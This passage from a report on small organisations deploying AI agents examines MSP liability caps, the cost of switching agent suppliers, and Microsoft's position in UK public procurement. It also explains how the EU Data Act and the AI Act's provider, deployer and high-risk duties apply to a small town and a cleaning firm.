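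The law firm Cooley notes in *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* that private organisations can also use the EU's clauses for public buyers. But a firm of 12 people is unlikely to add them to a contract, and a platform with millions of customers wouldn't sign them. As with the town, the contract worth discussing is the one with the local contractor, in this case the MSP.

The cap on liability deserves the most attention. Suppose the MSP charges €1,000 a month and limits its liability to one year's fees, a common formula. If the agent sends a client's alarm code to a stranger and a burglary causes €40,000 of damage, the MSP owes at most €12,000, even if it is entirely at fault. The cleaning company or its insurer must cover the other €28,000. The owner could ask for a higher cap on data leaks, perhaps equal to what the MSP's insurance pays. The MSP may well agree, since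 its insurer would bear most of the cost.

The owner should also ask the company's own insurer whether the policy covers mistakes by an AI agent. If neither the MSP nor the insurer will cover a leaked alarm code, the cheapest solution is to move the codes out of the mailbox before the agent can access it.

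## Why it is hard to change supplier

The town's best argument at renewal is that it could leave, so it matters whether it really could. A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost more than the customer would gain. Most causes of lock-in are much older than AI agents, but agents add a new one and make others worse. The evidence from councils is about office software and AI in general, not agents.

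### Five causes of lock-in

Suppose the invented town wants to move its agent to another platform and hires a new integrator to rebuild it. The work takes 120 hours, which might divide up like this:

| Cause of lock-in | What it means for the town | Old or new | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the supplier's format | Somebody has to convert past conversations and requests | Old | 20 |
| Configuration that nobody can export | Somebody has to re-enter the instructions, rebuild the connectors and repeat the tests | Mostly new | 50 |
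| Login and permissions tied to one office suite | The new agent needs its own accounts and access rights | Old, but agents need more access | 20 |
| Knowledge held only by the integrator | The new integrator has to work out why the old agent was set up as it was | Old, but worse with agents | 30 |
| Bundled prices | The old agent is cheap because the town buys other products with it | Old | None, but the saving shrinks |

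Councils already worry about losing control of their data. One officer told Fenning that their council had spent 18 months renegotiating contracts to keep control over where and how it moves data, because otherwise "vendors will control the data flows".

An AI agent's configuration adds to the difficulty of changing supplier. Billing software has settings too, but an agent's behaviour depends on the combination of its instructions, tool descriptions, documents and model, so the same text may work differently on another platform. A clerk could copy the instructions in a minute, but would need to run a round of tests to find out whether the new agent still refuses to reveal, for example, who complained about a dog.

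An agent built on Microsoft's platform can use the accounts and permissions that employees already have. With another company's platform, somebody has to set these up again. Ties of this kind already cost small councils money. Killinghall Parish Council's *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)*, sent to Britain's competition regulator, describes a council of nine councillors and one clerk that wanted to use Microsoft Teams. To use Teams fully, all ten people needed Microsoft email accounts, at £110 each a year. The council had not planned for the extra £1,100 a year and complains that nobody explained the requirement at the outset. This is one customer's version of events, but few published cases involve an organisation so small.

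Bundled prices make changing supplier less attractive, although they don't make it more work. Under a five-year agreement between Microsoft and the British government, public bodies get savings on Microsoft 365, cloud services, business applications and Copilot, according to IT Pro's *UK government inks five-year cloud and AI deal with Microsoft*. A rival that sells only agents therefore has to compete with the discounted price of an add-on.

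The integrator's knowledge is the easiest to overlook. The integrator's technician may know that the agent ignores one of the crew's two calendars because the crew stopped updating it last spring. If nobody wrote that down, the new integrator will probably connect both calendars, and a resident will get the wrong date.

### Changing the model and changing the platform

Changing the model is often easy. Many platforms offer several models, so the builder picks another from a list and repeats the town's tests. This might take only a day, even with some changes to the instructions.

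Changing the platform means redoing nearly everything in the table. If a town asks about lock-in, a salesperson may truthfully say that it can use any model, but leave out the high cost of changing the platform.

The integrator can spread that expense across its 60 towns. If it moved them all to a new platform, it would need about 120 hours to rebuild the template and four more hours per town for local details. At €90 an hour, the 360 hours would cost €32,400, or €540 per town. A town that leaves the integrator has to pay for all 120 hours itself, so the integrator is probably harder for it to replace than the platform or the model.

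### When switching pays

Switching pays if the yearly saving multiplied by the years of use is greater than the one-off cost.

For the town, 120 hours of work at €90 an hour costs €10,800. Running the old and new systems side by side until the new one works costs another €4,000, which brings the cost of the move to €14,800. If the new agent saves €3,000 a year, the town recovers that cost after 4.9 years. Over a four-year contract, the town would save only €12,000, a net loss of €2,800.

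The same figures show how much extra a supplier can charge a locked-in customer. Spread over four years, the cost of leaving is €3,700 a year. If a rival offered an equally good agent for €18,000 a year, the current supplier could charge almost €21,700, or about 21% more, before the town would save money by switching.

The town can reduce the cost of leaving, mostly by preparing before it wants to leave:

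| Situation | Hours per town | One-off cost | Years to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 120 | €14,800 | 4.9 |
| The connectors follow a common standard | 95 | €12,550 | 4.2 |
| The town also keeps its own instructions, test questions and notes on the set-up | 60 | €9,400 | 3.1 |
| Twenty towns move together, without other preparation | 10 | €4,900 | 1.6 |

The last row assumes that the 20 towns share one template and that each needs four hours of local work. Changing supplier together helps far more than anything a town can do alone, though all 20 councils would have to agree on a date.

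These sums leave out the mistakes a new agent makes in its first weeks and the chance that the new supplier will raise its price after the first contract. But the old supplier may offer a discount once it sees that the town has a serious alternative, which would save the town money without a move. AI tools could also cut the hours by drafting instructions and connectors, but they can't recover the reason for ignoring a calendar if nobody recorded it.

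### How concentrated the suppliers are

One participant in *Fault Lines* described councils as "sort of at the mercy of vendors". Lyu and colleagues cite Microsoft's £1 billion in public contracts as evidence of how powerful the suppliers are. They say this is nearly three times Palantir's total and far more than the rest of the market combined.

The figure has almost nothing to do with councils. It comes from a tracker of AI contracts by Tussell, a company that sells data on government contracts to suppliers. The current version, *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026), puts Microsoft's total at £1.03 billion. UKAuthority's *Predictive analytics accounts for most of public sector’s AI spending* gives the same amount for a single ten-year contract, under which Microsoft supplies a weather-forecasting supercomputer to the Met Office, the national weather service. That contract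 therefore accounts for essentially all of Microsoft's total.

The comparisons also need correcting. When UKAuthority reported on the tracker, Palantir had £375 million and Microsoft had "nearly three times" as much. By October 2026, Palantir had £670 million and Microsoft had about one and a half times as much. On these figures, Microsoft never had more than the rest of the market combined. The Met Office contract was just under a third of the £3.45 billion total in Think Digital Partners' *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (2025), and is now about a fifth of a £5.2 billion total.

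The tracker also doesn't show that councils are free of Microsoft. Tussell looks for AI-related words in the titles and descriptions of contracts, so it would probably miss a council that added Copilot to a general software agreement. Blackpool is the only council among the ten largest buyers, with £300 million. Hochtief, a construction company, has the same total as a supplier, so this looks like one contract for a building.

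Better evidence on councils comes from an independent researcher who sent freedom of information requests to English local authorities and received detailed responses from 24. The researcher's *Submission to the CMA Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's Business Software* (2026) reports that 21 of 22 authorities had never held a competition open to other office platforms and had only invited resellers to compete on the price of Microsoft licences. None had evaluated a rival AI assistant before adopting Copilot, which was almost always added to the existing agreement.

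The published version omits the researcher's name and the councils' replies. The submission also argues for intervention against Microsoft, and its estimate that councils overspend by £50 million to £100 million a year depends on an assumption about how much competition usually saves. The finding about tenders is more reliable, because it depends only on a yes or no from each council. It means that the councils chose an AI supplier when they chose their word processor, in many cases long before agents existed. It doesn't prove that they chose badly, since some may have been right to think a competition would be a waste of time.

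Technology spending as a whole is also concentrated. According to Tussell's *Tech Titans Webinar 2025* (2025), 150 companies, or 2% of suppliers, receive 84% of what the British public sector spends on technology. But many of them are resellers, so a council can change the company it buys from and still use the same software.

### What the law can do

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers a right to switch between cloud services. These include most software that runs online, so the right should cover agent platforms. The main rules are:

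- The customer can start a switch with no more than two months' notice.
- The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete it, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible.
- The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.
- The supplier may charge only its own costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing.

For the town, this would help most with the 20 hours of data conversion, because the supplier has to hand over data in a common, machine-readable format. The ban on charges would help less, because it covers only what the old supplier charges for the move, and most of the €14,800 goes to the new integrator. The Act also lets suppliers charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early and withhold material that would reveal their trade secrets. The town can probably take the instructions it wrote itself, but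 it can't take the platform's own connectors.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these duties for custom-made services and small suppliers, so a buyer should check the version in force. A town in Britain or the United States can't rely on the Act, so the exit clauses in its contract matter more.

Britain may instead impose rules on one company. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" for its business software, which more than a million British businesses and public bodies use (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The status would let the CMA impose legal obligations written specifically for Microsoft, according to the law firm Macfarlanes in *Getting down to business*. The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

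The freedom of information researcher wants one such obligation to give rival AI assistants the same access to the office suite as Copilot. If that happened, the town could use another company's agent with its existing files and accounts, so setting up login and permissions would take less time. In November the regulator also sent out a questionnaire on how cloud developers use identity and access management, the systems that control who can sign in and what they can open (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

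### Open standards, open models and shared software

The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, reduces the need for separate connectors. Linking three agent platforms to four town systems could take 12 connectors without a standard, but only seven implementations if each platform and system supports the protocol. Anthropic published it in 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have adopted it.

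If the company behind the town's repair system offers such a connection, the new agent can use it too. But the standard saves only 25 of the 120 hours in the example, because it doesn't carry over the instructions, approval steps or test results, and somebody still has to decide what the new agent may do in the repair system. It also doesn't help a town whose repair system has no usable interface, a common problem in the German pilots.

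Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A supplier can't withdraw a copy that the town's integrator already has, so the agent could keep using the model that passed its tests. But somebody has to run the model on suitable computers and keep them secure. An integrator or a shared IT body could do this for many towns, but a clerk could not do it alone. An open-weight model removes only the town's dependence on the model developer, usually the easiest party in the chain to replace, so the town could still be unable to leave its integrator.

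Joint ownership of software makes it even easier for councils to change supplier, because they can inspect the configuration and hire someone else to maintain it. Fenning heard of one authority that built a document translation tool and released the code for others to use. Some participants in *Fault Lines* wanted a nationally owned "sovereign AI", though one warned that people might distrust a model run by the government. For a small town, a shared agent with published settings would be more useful than a national model. The town would still depend on whoever maintained the agent, but it would have a say in choosing them.

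### Organisations that left

A few English authorities have moved their office software from Microsoft to Google. The freedom of information researcher reports that one London borough compared the market and now pays 78% less per user than Microsoft quoted for a similar package. Two more boroughs moved through a shared service to cut costs. A county council that compared the two companies some years ago found that changing would cost more than it saved.

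These results are compatible because the boroughs' saving is in the yearly price, while the county also counted the cost of moving. The submission doesn't give the boroughs' moving cost, so readers can't work out from it how long they took to recover that cost. The boroughs also swapped one large American supplier for another. They got a better price, but their next move may be just as hard.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein chose open-source software instead, partly to depend less on any single company. It replaced Microsoft Office with LibreOffice on most of its computers, and in October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source email. Staff complained about email problems during the move. The state government expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to make a one-off investment of €9 million that year. The savings would cover that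 investment in about seven months, though this excludes earlier spending.

Both examples concern office software in organisations with thousands of users. Schleswig-Holstein could also rely on Dataport, its public IT provider. A saving of €500 per employee would be worth €5 million to an organisation with 10,000 staff, but only €5,000 to a town hall with ten. The town hall would still need someone to plan the move, convert the files and answer questions for weeks afterwards.

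A partial exit is more realistic for most small organisations. A council can cut back on Copilot, for example, without moving any files. Some of Fenning's interviewees expected councils that had bought it for all their staff to do this when their contracts were up for renewal, because of the cost and the lack of evidence that it helped.

In June 2026 a committee of British MPs called for more radical steps, including compulsory new competitions for contracts, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The committee also wanted the government to publish a fully costed plan for leaving Palantir's health data platform by the end of the year. A small town could write a one-page version that lists what it would need to rebuild, who could do the work and roughly what it would cost.

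### The case for staying

Even so, a small organisation may be right to stay with one large supplier. If a town uses Microsoft for its office software and another company for its agent, it has two sets of accounts to close when an employee leaves, two places to check for unusual activity, and two support teams that may blame each other's company for a fault. The ConnectWise theft showed how much damage an attacker can do through one extra company with access to customers' mail.

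The clerk's time also reduces the saving. If looking after the second system takes two hours a month and the clerk's time costs €40 an hour, that comes to €960 a year, almost a third of the €3,000 saving. The time to recover the cost of moving then rises from 4.9 years to 7.3. Few people would accept that long a wait, particularly in a market where products change every few months.

Killinghall's experience supports staying with Microsoft as well as leaving it. The council complains, fairly, that Microsoft makes it expensive to combine Teams with another company's email. Until a regulator changes that, a council of ten people may be better off buying both from Microsoft than spending evenings making two companies' products work together.

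But a customer who can't leave has no protection if the price rises or the product gets worse. Fenning advises councils to avoid long contracts where possible and to choose systems that work with others. The cheapest precaution is for the town to keep its own copy of the agent's instructions, test questions and list of connectors, and to update it whenever the integrator changes something. In the invented example, those records save 35 hours, or €3,150, if the town leaves. If it stays, the clerk can use them to look up what the agent is supposed to do without calling the integrator.

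## What the EU AI Act requires of small deployers and integrators

An organisation's duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on what its AI system is for and whose name the system carries, and hardly at all on the organisation's size. A town that records what its agent does, in case it changes supplier, can use that record to work out its duties. The Act requires little more than some staff training and a notice that residents are dealing with AI if the agent only answers questions and files repair requests. It requires far more if the agent sorts job applicants or assesses benefit claims, but those extra requirements don't apply until 2 December 2027.

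That date comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It postponed the strictest rules by 16 months and softened a few others, so guides that still give August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems are out of date. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the changes marked.

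### Is the agent an AI system?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. This clearly covers software that uses an AI model to decide what to do next. It probably doesn't cover a mail rule that forwards every message with "invoice" in the subject line, even if the rule is sold as an agent, because the rule doesn't infer anything.

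The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission has confirmed that the Act's existing definitions cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. More detail may follow, because its draft guidelines on high-risk systems discuss "complex or agentic systems", according to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* by the consultancy Management Solutions.

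The Act applies to deployers in the EU and to suppliers anywhere that put AI systems on the EU market. An American integrator that runs an agent for an Irish town therefore has to follow the Act. A town in Ohio has to follow it only if people use its agent's output in the EU.

### Is the organisation the provider or the deployer?

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. Both definitions expressly include public authorities, and neither has a threshold for staff, turnover or population, so even the government of a village of 300 people is a deployer if it uses a chatbot.

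An organisation remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers. The invented cleaning company is therefore still the deployer, rather than its MSP or office manager.

It is less clear who the deployer is when an employee uses ChatGPT without approval. The employee isn't following instructions, but drafting a letter to a resident isn't a personal activity either. A council could be the deployer of a tool it doesn't know its staff use, and the safest course is to assume that it is.

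The provider's role is harder to assign, because several companies may have shaped the same agent. If the integrator sells its agent to 60 towns under its own brand, it is the provider. A reseller that passes on Microsoft's licences under Microsoft's name is normally only a distributor, which has few duties unless the system is high-risk. But an MSP that writes instructions, adds documents and connects a mailbox on Copilot Studio might have developed a new AI system or only set up Microsoft's. The Act has no rule on how much configuration creates a new system.

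### How a customer or integrator becomes the provider

A customer can be the provider from the start. A town that has an agent built and puts it into service under its own name, for example as "the Town of Millbrook's assistant", fits the definition even if its staff wrote none of the code.

An organisation can also become the provider of a high-risk system later, under Article 25, if it does one of the following:

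- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a supplier advertises its agent for booking appointments and a customer tells it to rank job applicants, the customer has changed the purpose and becomes the provider. If the supplier had advertised it for ranking applicants, the supplier would be the provider and the customer only a deployer. A customer who keeps the sales brochure may therefore be able to show who is responsible.

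Once a customer has taken over as provider, the original provider has to help it comply. In Osborne Clarke's version of the amended Act, this includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and giving access for tests. However, the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers have good reason to put this restriction in their terms, and a customer who overlooks it would have to comply without their help.

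For the first route, rebranding, the Act leaves room for a contract that allocates the provider's obligations differently, but it has no such wording for the other two routes. Even for rebranding, an authority might not have to accept what the parties agreed.

The Act also leaves unclear who becomes the provider when an integrator changes a system's purpose at a customer's request. Article 25 covers deployers, distributors and any "other third-party" that makes such a change. If the cleaning company's owner asks for applicant ranking and the MSP's technician types the instruction, either could count as having made the change. An MSP would be wise to refuse such requests or to agree in writing who becomes the provider.

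### Is the use high-risk?

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It also does so if the system's intended use is on a list in Annex III. Small organisations are most likely to meet the second test, in these areas:

- selecting job applicants, or managing and evaluating staff
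- deciding who gets essential public benefits and services
- admitting or assigning people to schools and training
- classifying emergency calls or setting priorities for emergency services
- keeping water, gas, heating, electricity or road traffic safe.

The list of high-risk uses includes some that look like ordinary administration. Suppose the cleaning company's agent also decides which cleaner goes to which client. If it picks whoever is free and lives nearest, this is probably not high-risk. If it gives the best clients to the cleaners with the fewest complaints, it allocates tasks based on individual behaviour, which is on the list. The list also covers a water district's agent if its failure could let unsafe water into the pipes, because that makes it a safety component. An agent that only schedules meter readings is not a safety component.

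Article 6(3) offers a way out for systems that are on the list but don't pose a significant risk. It applies if the system only:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves something a person has already finished
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepares for an assessment.

The Commission's draft examples include classifying documents, rearranging information and supplying references to the rules, without judging the particular case, according to *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* by the law firm ADVANT Nctm.

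The exception never covers profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance or economic situation. Most agents that rank or assess people therefore can't use it. A provider that relies on the exception has to write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

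None of these tests depends on what an agent can access. The cleaning company's mail agent could have full control of a mailbox containing payslips and alarm codes without being high-risk, because answering clients' mail isn't on the list. The Act's rules on logs, human oversight and security for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to it, even though it is the agent that could do the company the most damage. Lawmakers designed the list around decisions that affect people's rights and safety, and data protection law covers part of the rest. An agent that is not high-risk under the Act can still be unsafe.

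### What applies, and from when

| Duty | Who has it | From |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Avoid banned practices | Everyone | 2 February 2025, with additions on 2 December 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output in machine-readable form | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
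| Label AI text on public matters that nobody has reviewed | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversee and monitor a high-risk system and keep its logs | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Mainly public bodies that deploy high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Design, test and document a high-risk system | Providers | 2 December 2027 |

Article 4 originally required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. They now have to take measures that support AI literacy, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the amending law's preamble, stakeholders reported that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation, and data indicated that it was an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. Article 4 also covers outsiders who operate the system for the organisation, such as the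 integrator's technician. For the town, an hour of training on the agent's typical mistakes, how to stop it and what not to paste into it would probably be enough, along with a dated record of who attended.

Most small organisations can already avoid the banned practices, but they could break one ban by accident. Since February 2025 employers have not been allowed to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If the cleaning company switched on a phone feature that rates how friendly or stressed its staff sound, it would probably break this rule.

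### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Under Article 50, a provider must design its system so that people learn they are interacting with AI, at the latest when the interaction starts. The European Commission applies this to systems made for a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI communicates directly with a person. The town's chat agent meets that test, as does the cleaning company's mail agent if it sends its own replies. If the office manager reads and sends each draft, the agent doesn't communicate directly with clients, so they needn't be told.

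Disclosure isn't required where it's obvious that the other side is AI, but the Commission wants this exception read narrowly. A cartoon robot next to the chat window might make it obvious to some users but not to others. A first line such as "I'm an AI assistant and can make mistakes" takes a minute to add and removes the doubt.

The duty falls on the provider alone. Most of the products in the AI Agent Index did not disclose by default that they were AI, and this rule does not require a town that only deploys one of them to add the disclosure. The town should add it anyway, since residents will blame the town if it is missing.

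Providers also have to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect where they came from. A provider whose system was on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This duty also applies to a town that had a chatbot built under its own name. The town can hardly develop its own marking method, so it has to ask the platform or the integrator whether the output carries a mark. A voluntary code of practice describes methods that the Commission accepts, and providers that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply.

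Deployers themselves must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. Such matters include public administration and services, so a town's article about new rules for building permits would be covered. The reviewer has to know the subject and examine the substance, not just correct the spelling. Had this rule applied to Tromsø's report on school closures, the managers' general read-through would have been a weak basis for leaving off the label.

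Text from before 2 August 2026 needs no label. A chat reply to one resident is probably not "published". The town might want to label an FAQ page that its agent wrote and nobody checked, though having the clerk check it would be better.

### Duties for high-risk uses

From December 2027, Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk responsible for an agent that only the integrator can stop would lack that authority, so many current arrangements would not comply.

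The deployer also has to:

- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authority if it appears to pose a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them
- tell its workers and their representatives before using such a system on them
- keep the logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

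Copilot Studio's default retention period of 30 days would be far too short for the logs. The town must keep logs only "as far as it controls them", so if only the integrator can open them, the town may have nothing that it must keep, but then it can't properly monitor the system either. The contract should specify who stores the logs.

Public authorities must also register their use of the system in the EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. Someone acting on the town's behalf can register its use, so an integrator could do this for all 60 towns.

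This registration duty has formally applied since August 2026, because the amending law postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the article on registration is in a later section. But the article that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed, so there is presumably nothing to register before December 2027.

Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems on the list. The assessment must describe how they will use the system and how often, who it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what happens when something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must send the result to the market surveillance authority. The cleaning company would not have to do this, even if it used such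 a system on job applicants.

A small town can reuse parts of its data protection assessment and, in similar cases, rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The EU's AI Office also has to supply a questionnaire. Suppose the assessment takes 30 hours from scratch and five hours to adapt. If the integrator, as provider, did it once and each of its 60 towns adapted it, the total would be 330 hours (30 + 60 × 5) instead of 1,800. Adapting it locally still matters because only somebody local would know, for example, that half the applicants for a certain benefit don't speak the official language.

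### Older systems and the 2030 deadline

Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. There is no such deadline for systems meant for private firms. The amendments changed the date the rules start but not the 2030 deadline.

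The exemption applies to a type of system. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling others of the same type and model if the design is unchanged. A benefits tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore reach new towns until the summer of 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules. A town that buys in 2028 should ask which rules the tool meets, because it may have to replace or upgrade the tool two years later.

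This exemption fits machines better than agents. Microsoft replaced the default model in Copilot Studio while customers' agents were in use, and an integrator may edit instructions every week. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A new model might count, since it can change how accurately the agent judges applications, but a new phone number in the instructions surely doesn't. Anyone who plans to rely on the exemption would need to record every change and would depend on the supplier not making a large one. For most agents it is probably safer to plan for December 2027.

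### Which guidelines are final

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The examples in the draft may change before the Commission adopts them.

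The Commission's guidelines won't be binding even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are likely to follow the Commission's reading, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes. A small organisation that departs from the guidelines should record why.

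The Commission also has to produce guidelines on Article 25, for which the Act sets no deadline. These matter more to integrators than the guidelines on high-risk uses, because they could settle when a customer's new instruction makes somebody a provider. An integrator should check whether either set is final before building a product around it.

Technical standards are also late. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Without those standards, a three-person integrator has no checklist for requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy, and is less able than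 a large supplier to pay lawyers to interpret them.

### Case 1: the town uses a supplier's branded chatbot

If a town's website has a chatbot that carries the supplier's name and answers questions about bins, permits and opening hours, the supplier is the provider and the town is the deployer. This use isn't high-risk.

The supplier has to make sure residents know they are talking to AI and the output carries a machine-readable mark. The town has to support its staff's AI literacy. The town doesn't need to register anything or assess the effect on fundamental rights, and this won't change in December 2027.

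It is less clear whether the town is a provider if the supplier replaces its own logo with the town's, as Citibot offers to do for American governments. The rebranding rule in Article 25 doesn't apply here because it covers only high-risk systems. But a provider is also anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name, and a supplier that adapts its chatbot to the town might be developing one for it. The town can avoid the question by leaving the supplier's name visible, for example in a "provided by" line under the chat window.

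### Case 2: the town has a chatbot built under its own name

Suppose the town now pays an integrator to build an agent that answers questions and files repair requests, and launches it under its own name. The town is then both provider and deployer. If the integrator copies the same template for 60 towns and each uses its own name, there may be 60 providers of nearly identical agents, and none of those towns could explain how its agent works.

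In practice, the town's extra duties are the notice to residents and the machine-readable mark. The contract should make the integrator responsible for both, so that the town has a claim if the integrator doesn't do the work. The town should also test both before launch.

The bigger risk is that somebody later gives the agent a new task that makes it high-risk, which would give the town the duties of a manufacturer. As long as the agent only files repair requests, the town's duties as provider take perhaps an afternoon.

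### Case 3: the town lets the agent assess housing support

The town's clerk has a backlog of applications for help with rent. Somebody adds an instruction for the agent to read each applicant's income statements and tell the clerk who qualifies.

The Act lists evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use, and its preamble names housing assistance as one of these benefits. The list covers systems that evaluate eligibility as well as those that grant or refuse benefits, so the agent is covered even though the clerk takes the final decision. The exception for preparatory tasks probably doesn't apply, because the agent judges a person's economic situation, which is profiling.

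An agent with a more limited role might stay outside the strict rules. It could explain the conditions for housing support to anyone who asks, or check that an application contains all the required pages and sort them for the clerk. The care application system in Borken split and named documents, which resembles the Commission's examples of preparation, but it also extracted financial details for a check on the applicant's assets, which is much closer to an assessment. The provider of such a system would need to explain carefully in writing where preparation ends and assessment begins.

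If the town goes ahead with its own agent, it has the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. It would have to run a risk management process, test the agent against measures set in advance, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, declare that the agent conforms to the Act, and attach the EU's CE mark. A town of 8,000 with one clerk cannot do this. If the town instead bought a product from a supplier that accepts the provider's role, it would be left with the duties in Articles 26 and 27, which are demanding but feasible with help.

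None of these high-risk rules applies until December 2027, so the town could start now without breaching this part of the Act. However, it would be unwise to build a service that the town may have to withdraw or rebuild by August 2030, and wrong refusals could harm residents in the meantime.

### Case 4: the firm points a general agent at job applicants

The cleaning company's mail agent becomes a high-risk system when the company tells it to sort job applicants. The high-risk list includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The exception doesn't apply because sorting people by how promising they look is profiling.

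From December 2027, the company would probably become the provider under Article 25, because it changed the purpose of an agent that wasn't sold for recruitment. As the provider, the 12-person firm would need the same kind of documentation, testing and CE mark as a software company. If the platform's terms forbid high-risk uses, the platform wouldn't have to help. The firm could assess its own compliance, since biometric systems are the only high-risk uses on the list that currently involve an outside assessor.

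If the company began sorting applicants before December 2027, it could argue that its system was already in service and that the exemption for older systems applies. That argument might work until the first significant change, possibly a new model, and the company would have to prove how the agent worked before. The argument is of little use to a company that can read 30 applications in an evening.

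The cheapest solution is to delete the instruction. The agent can still thank applicants and move their mail to a folder for the owner to read, because neither task involves judging them. If the company receives hundreds of applications a year, it could buy a recruitment product from a supplier that accepts the provider's role. The company would then have to oversee the product, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is being used, but it wouldn't have to prove that the product complies.

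### Whether the relief for SMEs helps

The Act contains several concessions for SMEs, broadly firms with fewer than 250 staff. The 2026 amendments extended one of them, a simpler quality management system, from the smallest firms to all SMEs.

| Relief | Helps SMEs that are providers | Helps SMEs that are deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Short form for technical documentation | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
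| Simpler quality management system | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
| Lower fees for outside assessments | Yes, where the Act requires one | No |
| Priority access to supervised test schemes | Yes | Hardly |
| Training, advice and templates | Yes | Yes |
| Lower limits on fines | Yes | Yes |

A small integrator that sells a benefits tool gains from most of these concessions. The cleaning company gains very little while it remains a deployer, as almost all small firms will. None of the concessions removes a duty to oversee a high-risk system, keep its logs or label a text. The company would qualify for the short form and the simpler quality system only if it became the provider of a high-risk system, which it should avoid.

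There is good reason not to exempt small deployers, since losing a job or a rent subsidy because of a bad AI assessment is just as harmful when the employer has 12 staff or the town has 8,000 people. A town with no IT department may also be more likely to miss the error. Lawmakers could still have done more to reduce the work without reducing the protection, for example by requiring providers to supply a completed draft of the rights assessment and a one-page guide for the person who oversees the system. A town can ask for both in its contract.

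Municipalities almost certainly don't count as SMEs. The Act takes its definition of an SME from a 2003 Commission recommendation about enterprises, meaning bodies that engage in an economic activity, and a town hall that issues permits and pays benefits doesn't fit. The Act also names local public authorities separately from SMEs where it calls for training and advice. A town therefore gets the training and advice but can't use the shorter forms meant for SMEs, even if it has only three employees.

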